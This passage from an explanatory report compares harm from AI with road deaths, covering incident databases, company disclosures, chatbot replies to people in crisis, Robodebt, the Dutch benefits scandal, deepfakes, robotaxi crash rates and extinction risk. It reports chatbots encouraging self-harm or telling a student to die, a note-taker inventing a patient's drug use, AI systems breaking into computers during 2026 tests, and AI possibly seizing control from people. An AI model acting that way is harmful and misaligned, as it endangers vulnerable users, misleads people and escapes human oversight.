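In the biggest group of incidents, people use AI to hurt other people, which makes these incidents a poor match for car accidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, voices or video. The share due to AI that was not capable or robust enough fell over the same period. This might mean that the technology became more reliable, but many more deepfake stories would also reduce that share, even if systems failed as often as before.

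Most recorded incidents did limited damage of any one kind. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1 (negligible) for direct financial harm, and only ten were rated 5, the highest level. But a growing share of incidents seem to be serious in several ways at once. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in more than one category almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the total number of incidents rose by 56%.

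Two samples give only a rough idea of the share of incidents that involve death or serious injury. Chincholikar and Chawla rated 42 of 307 incidents, or 14%, as severe. That is probably high for AI in general, because a sixth of their sample came from Tesla and General Motors, whose products can kill people much more easily than a search engine can. In an older set of 99 hand-classified incidents, the AI Incident Database lists six as severe, a level that also covers near misses and some non-physical harm. The share with an actual death or serious injury could be lower than either figure.

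### Why the counts are not a harm rate

The harm identity from the first section needs another term before it can describe a database:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harmful events that reach the database.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents mixes changes in use, in risk per use and in press coverage. Suppose that use of a product triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists cover the same share of cases as before. Recorded incidents then rise by 50%, even though each use is safer. They would also rise by 50% if use and risk stayed the same but editors became more interested in AI and journalists covered 50% more cases. The actual rise of 55% in 2025 is compatible with either explanation.

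Dividing incidents by a measure of use doesn't solve the problem unless the measure fits the incidents. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of users in 2025 was about 2.6 times that of 2024, so recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by 40%. That fall means very little, because the number of ChatGPT users doesn't measure how many people are exposed to facial recognition or how often scammers clone voices. Automated driving is one of the few areas where companies report something like exposure.

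Databases probably capture a tiny share of events, and their coverage is certainly uneven. Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and news outlets prefer events that are dramatic, sudden and easy to photograph. Mengesha and colleagues add that stories in English are over-represented. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of reports while others fade or come and go. The OECD calls its monitor a tracker of "media discourse", and observes that incidents have received more coverage recently but have shrunk as a share of all AI news.

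Some small harms are recorded as incidents because a journalist happens to hear of them. In 2026 an Australian woman discovered that the AI note-taker at her urologist's appointment had made up a claim that she took illegal drugs. The national broadcaster ran the story, and the case was then recorded as an incident. Nobody knows how many other patients have similar errors in their files, and most of those patients are unaware of the errors.

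Automatic collection has the opposite problem, because it can count the same event repeatedly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. These covered only three cases, with four victims, and the rest were duplicates or general stories about the danger. The same search of the AI Incident Database produced 12 matches, which a language model estimated to involve between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two entries that summarised claims about very large numbers of conversations.

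Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers don't disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either. They did get a result for voice-clone fraud, but only by using a weak proxy for the number of people targeted. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues are certain that AI-assisted scams and intimate deepfakes happen, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

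The MIT scale is designed to rate individual incidents, so it also leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as people losing their jobs. The 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* are therefore no evidence that such harm is rare. An earlier version of the tracker had just one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. This is about what one would expect, since a list of events would not include a data centre's ongoing electricity use.

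The same goes for the rejected tenants and job applicants in Carlini's essay. If a screening tool handles a million applications and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it harms 10,000 people. Each receives an ordinary rejection and has no reason to call a newspaper. Incident databases are worst at finding this kind of harm, which is the kind that worries Carlini most.

### Companies rarely disclose incidents

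Companies know more than journalists about how their systems fail, so their own reports might fill some of the gaps. In the United States, listed companies must disclose in their filings risks and events that could affect the share price, and they can be sued for misleading investors. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings.

The researchers started with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 or later. They had to drop most of these because the incidents involved private or foreign companies, unnamed individuals or organisations that the researchers could not identify with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

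| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check whether the keyword search had missed any disclosures, the researchers took 40 of the incidents with no specific mention, read every relevant filing in full, and found nothing new.

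The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or formal legal trouble. Zillow, a property website that had bought homes with the help of an algorithm, reported an effect of about $304 million. General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. Companies were not detectably more likely to disclose severe incidents than mild ones, but the seven disclosures are too few to rule out even a large difference.

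None of this shows that companies broke the law. Investors care about profits, and a chatbot that gives one person terrible advice has no visible effect on the profits of a company like Alphabet. The sample is also lopsided, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft make up 78% of it.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a more lenient test, counting an incident as covered if the company had disclosed the *type* of risk involved. If a company had warned that its chatbots might produce offensive content, and one then insulted someone, the incident counted as covered even if the company never mentioned it. They matched 1,901 incidents to company filings from before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk in either period. When the researchers accepted a warning about any AI harm, 26% of incidents were still not covered.

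Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to elections. For example, in November 2024 Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings warned about harmful chatbot output. In the same month, changes to the company's Google search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but the filings disclosed no risk of that type.

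Harm to bystanders, in the first section's sense, goes unreported. Companies write about failures that could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, and have no financial reason to mention harm to people who can neither take their business elsewhere nor sue. Companies were the source for fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study. Securities filings therefore can't replace the missing reports, although laws that require incident reporting might.

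### People in crisis who use chatbots

The best-known statistic about chatbots and mental health comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

If the share has stayed the same, the figure for the 1.2 billion users of November 2026 is 1.8 million.

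These are people at risk who use the product, not people whom it has harmed. Any service with 800 million users has many suicidal people among them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.7 million adults in the United States, or about 1.4% of all adults, made a suicide plan in 2023. If ChatGPT's users resembled American adults, about 11 million of them would make such a plan in a year even if chatbots had no effect on them, so finding 1.2 million in a week is not surprising.

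The estimate is also sensitive to small detection errors because it measures something so rare. Suppose that the true share is only 0.05%, or 400,000 people, and that OpenAI's detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would then flag another 800,000 people, and the total would again be 1.2 million. Two thirds of the people flagged would be false positives, even though the system was right about 99.9% of other users. The estimate also misses people in danger who never mention it to a chatbot.

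A closer estimate of harm requires knowing how the chatbot responded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate this for the United States. They took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT users who are American and scaled up to include other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every month and every company. From OpenAI's own tests, they estimated that the default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

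| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation while the number of bad responses rose by two thirds, because use grew faster than safety improved. American road deaths followed the same pattern for most of the twentieth century. (The paper prints the last division upside down, but the answer is right.)

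The direction is more believable than the numbers. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share of bad responses was probably far below 60%. The calculation also assumes that Google's chatbot and the companion apps popular with teenagers behave like ChatGPT, and Google had published no comparable data by May 2026. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

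Even a perfect count of bad responses would not measure injuries, because some people ignore what a chatbot tells them. Others may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call someone. Families have sued over several suicides, and the transcript may be strong evidence in an individual case. Estimating the effect on the whole population would require knowing what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

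Experiments have so far tested milder outcomes, such as loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in 2025 by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Suicide is also too rare for a trial of this size to detect an effect on it.

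### Three harms with official figures

Where governments or international bodies have investigated a particular harm, their numbers are far better than those in the databases. These numbers also show that the amount of harm depends little on how advanced the technology is.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight of the year. This gave the wrong figure for almost everyone without a steady salary. For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would calculate that the student had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and would send a bill.

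Officials had used income averaging before, but usually as a starting point for a human check. Automation removed most of the checking and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In terms of the harm identity, the government raised both exposure, roughly fiftyfold, and the harm rate.

The Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Many people would not call the scheme AI, because the part that did the damage used no machine learning,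 only simple division by 26.

**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often demanding that they repay years of childcare benefits over a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

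By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, or more than €1.2 billion in total. Only part of that sum can be attributed to the model, because officials interpreted the law to mean that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, and fraud teams pursued many parents through their childcare agencies without using an algorithm. The model made some families, especially foreign ones, more likely to be subjected to a policy that was ruinous for anyone it affected. Nobody has worked out how many families would have escaped the policy without the model.

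**Sexual deepfakes of children.** The first two systems were older and much simpler than a modern chatbot, but tools that turn an ordinary photo into a sexual image need modern generative AI, though not the best of it. Many run on open-weight models, and their users need no technical skill. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported that at least 1.2 million children surveyed across 11 countries said someone had made sexual deepfakes of them in the past year. In some of those countries this was one child in 25.

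A survey is the right tool for a harm this common, although answers can be wrong and children can only report images they know about. Mengesha and colleagues point out that individual incident reports stop being useful once a harm is widespread enough to show up in a sample of the population. The same is true of sexual deepfakes of adults. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case from Florida, where police had arrested a man for making and sharing AI-generated sexual images of women, including a former neighbour. The case counts as one incident, even though it involved several women and the police feared there were more victims.

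## Will harm from AI rise and then fall as road deaths did?

Total harm from AI will probably rise for some years because use is growing fast, but nobody can say when it will peak. Small changes in the assumed growth rates can move the projected peak by a decade. Driverless taxis, the kind of AI with the best records of how much it is used, suggest that a rising total may not be bad news. Crashes involving robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator, are increasing along with their mileage, but human drivers would have had several times as many over the same distance.

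### How the peak depends on growth rates

As with road deaths, total harm from AI rises as long as use grows faster than harm per use falls. Harm per use is the harm rate times average severity.

In an invented example, use grows by 50% in the first year, about as fast as the share of US businesses using AI has been growing. The growth rate then falls by a fifth each year, to 40%, 32% and so on, while harm per use falls by 15% a year. Total harm rises in any year when use grows by more than 17.6% (1 ÷ 0.85 − 1). Use grows by 20.5% in the fifth year and 16.4% in the sixth, so harm peaks at the end of the fifth year, at 1.9 times its starting level.

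Other assumptions give very different peaks:

| Yearly fall in harm per use | Peak if growth slows by a fifth each year | Peak if growth slows by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | year 11, at 4.2 times the starting level | year 22, at 17 times |
| 10% | year 7, at 2.6 times | year 15, at 6.5 times |
| 15% | year 5, at 1.9 times | year 10, at 3.2 times |
| 20% | year 4, at 1.4 times | year 7, at 1.9 times |

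The two scenarios look almost the same for the first two years. Use grows by 50% in the first year in both, then by 40% in the first scenario and 45% in the second. But it eventually levels off at about nine times its starting level in the first scenario and almost 90 times in the second. The peak depends heavily on how big the market will get, which is hard to estimate from early data.

The table also assumes that harm per use falls steadily, which deaths per mile did not do in the 1960s. If harm per use stopped falling, total harm would rise until use stopped growing and then level off. People may also give AI more important jobs as they come to trust it. If average severity rises by 10% a year while the harm rate falls by 15%, harm per use falls by only 6.5%, and total harm in the original example peaks in year nine instead of year five, at almost twice the level. If AI spreads slowly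 in risky uses, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, average severity would instead fall as safer uses outgrew the rest.

### Waymo's crash rates

By June 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
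|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or other vehicle being counted) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

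The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on only three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the crash, in which two people reported back pain. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count under Waymo's rule. Waymo's defence, that police records don't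 list untouched human-driven cars either, is reasonable.

Waymo's own researchers developed these methods, but they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' body that rates new cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. The companies had to report incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that only 22% of 736 qualified.

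That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% less common, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

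The two studies agree less well on individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, but part of the gap probably comes from the weighting by district. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix.

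Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Airbags deploy in a Waymo whether or not anyone is inside, and they deploy far less often than in other cars, so Waymo's lower injury rate is not just due to having no driver and often no passenger to injure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so old cars explain little of the difference. The human average also includes drunk drivers, and nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers because there are no good figures for how many miles they drive. Waymo also has few freeway miles, and its cities have hardly any snow.

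Waymo's record shows the difference between gross and net harm. Its injury rate was 82% below the human rate at the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, and remained so six months later, after about 270 million. Injury crashes involving its cars must therefore have risen by roughly 60%, as its miles did, to about 183. But if those miles replaced human driving, the net effect was about 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo says that at least 841 people avoided injury, which assumes that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person.

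The rate may have stopped falling because other people now cause most of these crashes. Understanding AI examined 78 recent Waymo crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them, and fault was mixed or unclear in only four. Abrupt braking by robotaxis might explain some of these collisions, but Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Waymo may not be able to lower its crash rate much further while most of the cars around it have human drivers.

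### What we know about other robotaxis

According to IIHS, Waymo is the only American company that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so crash counts but not crash rates are available for most of its rivals. Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and May Mobility reported two, but without their mileage nobody can tell whether those results are good or bad.

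Tesla's record has led some people to claim that its cars are safer than human drivers and others to claim that they are more dangerous. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, eight times as many as human drivers would have, based on a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average driver is in a crash more often than that. Waymo's notes on method give national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so a human driver would have been in 2.6 crashes over 800,000 miles. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the insurers' study, Tesla had about three. That would make its cars, which still had human safety monitors on board, about as safe as ordinary drivers, but three crashes are far too few to be sure.

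Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles by the end of September. Nine happened between May and July and 15 in August and September. The newsletter treats this as a sign of worsening safety, but if both mileage figures are right, most of the driving also came after July, and crashes per mile fell by about half. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Tesla blacks out the descriptions in most of its crash reports, so outsiders can't check what it considers notable. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June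 about "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety data.

Apollo Go, the largest Chinese robotaxi service for which there are figures, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. China publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that government censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes. The public has therefore learned almost nothing about the safety of driverless cars from one of the world's largest deployments of them.

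### Why deaths are hard to judge

Injury crashes are common enough for Waymo's advantage to be clear, but deaths are not. If people die at a rate of λ per mile, and the deaths are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). NHTSA put the American rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. A fleet exactly that dangerous has only a 5% chance of a clean record once it has driven

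n = ln 20 ÷ λ = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000102 ≈ 294 million miles.

A company whose cars have driven 294 million miles without a death can therefore be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than average. It would need 465 million miles if there had been one death, and 617 million if there had been two.

Waymo has driven nearly far enough, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither death looks like the robotaxi's fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below average would have only a 55% chance of reaching 294 million miles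 without a death.

Showing that a fleet is *safer* takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% below average, it would need to drive roughly six billion miles for a 50% chance of proving that it was better than average. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would take about 30 years to drive that far.

The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figures include one death and the miles of both cars, but a robotaxi company would count the death against only its own miles. The fair benchmark for a single fleet is therefore higher than 1.02, which reduces the distance needed. But city streets are less deadly per mile than country roads, which lowers the benchmark and increases the distance needed.

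The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 paper that made this kind of calculation before large driverless fleets existed. The paper concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because the test fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to cover the distance. Waymo now drives 100 million miles in six months, but only because it launched before anyone could use death data to prove its cars were safe.

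### Finding more flaws does not mean more harm

Road deaths can be counted per mile driven, but software has no equivalent measure, which makes its statistics easy to misread. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

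A recorded vulnerability is more like a steering defect than a crash. The flaw usually existed before anyone found it, sometimes for years, and developers can fix it only once they know about it. The number of records is the number of existing flaws times the share that someone finds and reports. AI tools that search old code increase that share without adding flaws, so a surge in records could precede a fall in harm. But AI also writes a lot of new code, which may add flaws.

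The steady 1.4% implies that the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. If AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen. The figure for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. But a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm. One flaw may let criminals into three companies and another into three million computers, so total damage could have fallen while the count doubled, or risen much faster.

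### The case for deploying early

The best-known argument against waiting for safer technology comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing driverless cars on the roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their 500 scenarios varied in how quickly the cars spread and improved. In the long run, deploying early saved more lives in every scenario, and in some over half a million more. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

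A much simpler model with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. In it, a country has 40,000 road deaths a year. Driverless cars do 4% of its driving in their first year on sale, and their share grows by four percentage points a year. Under the early policy, they start out 10% safer than human drivers and gain five percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. Under the cautious policy, the country waits ten years and then gets cars that are 75% safer, which spread at the same pace. After 20 years, the early policy has saved about 237,000 lives and the cautious one 66,000. Only about 35,000 of the lives saved by the early policy are saved in the first decade, and the rest are saved in the second, when the cars are both common and very safe.

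The conclusion depends on the cars getting safer after launch. If the early cars stayed only 10% safer, they would save about 34,000 lives in 20 years, and waiting would be the better policy. The head start also loses much of its value if engineers can improve the cars just as quickly on test tracks and in simulation, or if early crashes turn the public against driverless cars for years.

A regulator also has to know that the cars are 10% safer, and proving that from deaths would take more than 20 billion miles of driving. Injury crashes are much more common, so about 70 million miles might be enough, but this assumes that cars with fewer injury crashes also cause fewer deaths.

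Events since 2017 don't test the model well. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, but its cars seem to have been much more than 10% safer than human drivers for most of the miles they have driven. They also spread slowly. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo accounts for less than 0.01% of American driving. At the national death rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over all the miles Waymo has driven, so it has saved few lives so far.

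What happened to Cruise, once Waymo's main competitor, shows that the fear of a backlash was reasonable. In 2023 another vehicle in San Francisco threw a woman in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up on robotaxis. But Waymo kept expanding, so the damage was mostly limited to the company responsible.

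Schneier contrasts two medical analogies. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* compared Waymo's results to those of a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. An author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars replied that regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths. That reply is weak, because trials of cancer drugs continue when patients die, as long as no more die with the treatment than without it. But the analogy also counts against companies that keep their mileage secret, since a drug company that reported deaths but not the number of patients would get no approval. Pedestrians also haven't consented to take part, as patients in a drug trial have.

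For most other uses of AI, the argument for early deployment is harder to make because nobody knows how often people cause harm when they do the same task. A regulator can't approve a legal chatbot for being 10% safer than the alternatives without knowing how often lawyers, friends and search engines give harmful advice.

### How AI differs from cars

Developers can often fix AI for all its users at once, which should make harm peak earlier and at a lower level. Stability control took years to reach most cars, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis improved greatly within a few months in 2025. But fixes don't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and they reach many products late because the makers are slow to install new versions.

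A single fault can also affect a whole fleet at once. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Shared faults don't necessarily raise average harm, but they concentrate it in rare, large events. If each of 10,000 cars independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, about one fails every day and engineers soon notice. If all 10,000 share a fault with the same daily chance of occurring, the average is still one failure a day, but the average wait is 27 years and then every car fails together. The 294-million-mile calculation treats deaths as independent, so it would give false confidence about a fleet with such a fault. For the same reason, an apparent peak in harm would be weaker evidence that the worst had passed.

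AI products change as they spread, which can raise or lower harm. New versions are usually better, but companies also use them in harder conditions. Waymo is adding freeways, new cities and a new vehicle, and most of its safety figures pool every version of its software to date, so they describe a fleet that it has partly replaced. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which human drivers supervise, drove 42% of its miles away from highways, up from 36% about a year earlier, according to Motorhead. City driving is harder, so this shift could hide improvements in the software.

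The causes of harm from AI are often hard to trace, which probably delays the fall. A Waymo records a crash with several sensors, and investigators can usually work out what happened. When a screening tool wrongly rejects someone, often nobody notices, so engineers can't correct the mistake and courts can't hold anyone liable. This also hides the rise in harm, so recorded harm may peak long after actual harm does.

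Many harms from AI are not deaths. Governments count deaths fairly reliably, and a death in 1972 is comparable to one in 2025, but a stolen deposit, a sexual deepfake and a wrongful debt notice have no common unit. Harm from AI may therefore follow several curves, with factual errors falling while fraud keeps rising. Fraud is particularly unlikely to follow the road curve because criminals, unlike dangerous bends in a road, adapt to each new defence.

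Use of AI is growing faster than institutions usually act, which should make the peak in harm higher. American traffic grew by about 4.6% a year in the two decades before 1972. At that rate, traffic would grow by about a quarter in the five years a law might take to pass. Business use of AI, growing at 49% a year, would increase more than sevenfold in the same time. But growth this fast can't last long, so the peak may also come sooner. The United States took most of a century to fill its roads with cars, while AI could run out of new users within a decade or two, although existing users might keep using it more.

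Finally, AI sometimes replaces a more dangerous human activity, and net harm may then fall from the start. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, injuries would rise only if more than about 5.6 miles of robotaxi travel replaced each mile of human driving. The benefit depends on what people would have done otherwise, since a robotaxi that replaces a drunk driver prevents much more harm than one that replaces a bus.

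## How do many small harms compare with a rare catastrophe?

Road crashes kill 1.16 million people a year worldwide. A yearly chance of human extinction of about 0.014%, or one in 7,000, would produce the same number of expected deaths. Published forecasts of extinction from AI fall on both sides of that figure, so people would have to agree on the chance of extinction before this comparison could help them decide whether catastrophe or everyday harm on that scale deserves priority. AI systems broke into real computers during tests in 2026, which makes severe harm more plausible but provides little evidence about the chance of extinction.

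### The frontier-first argument

People who put frontier risk first often argue that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible. Road deaths fell partly because people could learn from each crash, as manufacturers did when they redesigned early airbags. If an AI system killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, nobody could fix the design afterward. Safeguards would have to be in place beforehand, and their designers would have to rely on theory, tests and near misses.

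The next step is that a tail risk can outweigh steady harm in *expected loss*, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. If everyday harm kills D people a year and a catastrophe would kill N people, the expected losses are equal when the yearly probability of the catastrophe is

p = D ÷ N.

For the road toll and a world population of 8.2 billion,

p = 1,160,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00014, or 0.014%.

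A constant risk of that size would add up to about 1.4% over a century.

Roads are only a yardstick here. Nobody knows how many people deployed AI kills each year, but it is almost certainly far fewer than 1.16 million, and a smaller toll lowers the break-even probability. The last column uses an invented toll of 10,000 deaths a year:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Yearly probability that matches the road toll | Yearly probability that matches 10,000 deaths a year |
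|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than once a year | 1% |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 800 million | 0.15% | 0.0013% |
| 8.2 billion | 0.014% | 0.00012% |

The argument is much stronger for extinction than for lesser disasters. An AI disaster that killed a million people would have to happen more than once a year to match the number of deaths on the roads.

### Whose probability?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, the median forecast among subject experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), gives a median of 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

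Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about 0.039% a year, or 3.2 million expected deaths annually. That is nearly three times the number of people killed on the world's roads each year. The superforecasters' estimate is about 0.005% a year, or 400,000 expected deaths annually, which is a third of the number of road deaths.

Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. Experts on a danger may have chosen their field because they were already worried about it, but the superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%, according to a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. AI did reach that standard by 2025. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters'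 0.38% estimate of extinction risk as the sober answer, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

A more basic objection is that neither number is a measured frequency like deaths per mile, because there are no human extinctions to count. Waiting wouldn't help much. If the yearly risk were exactly 0.014%, humanity would have a 98.6% chance of surviving the next hundred years, so surviving them would be almost no evidence that the risk was lower. By the method used earlier for robotaxi deaths, it would take about 21,000 years without extinction to be 95% confident that the risk was lower.

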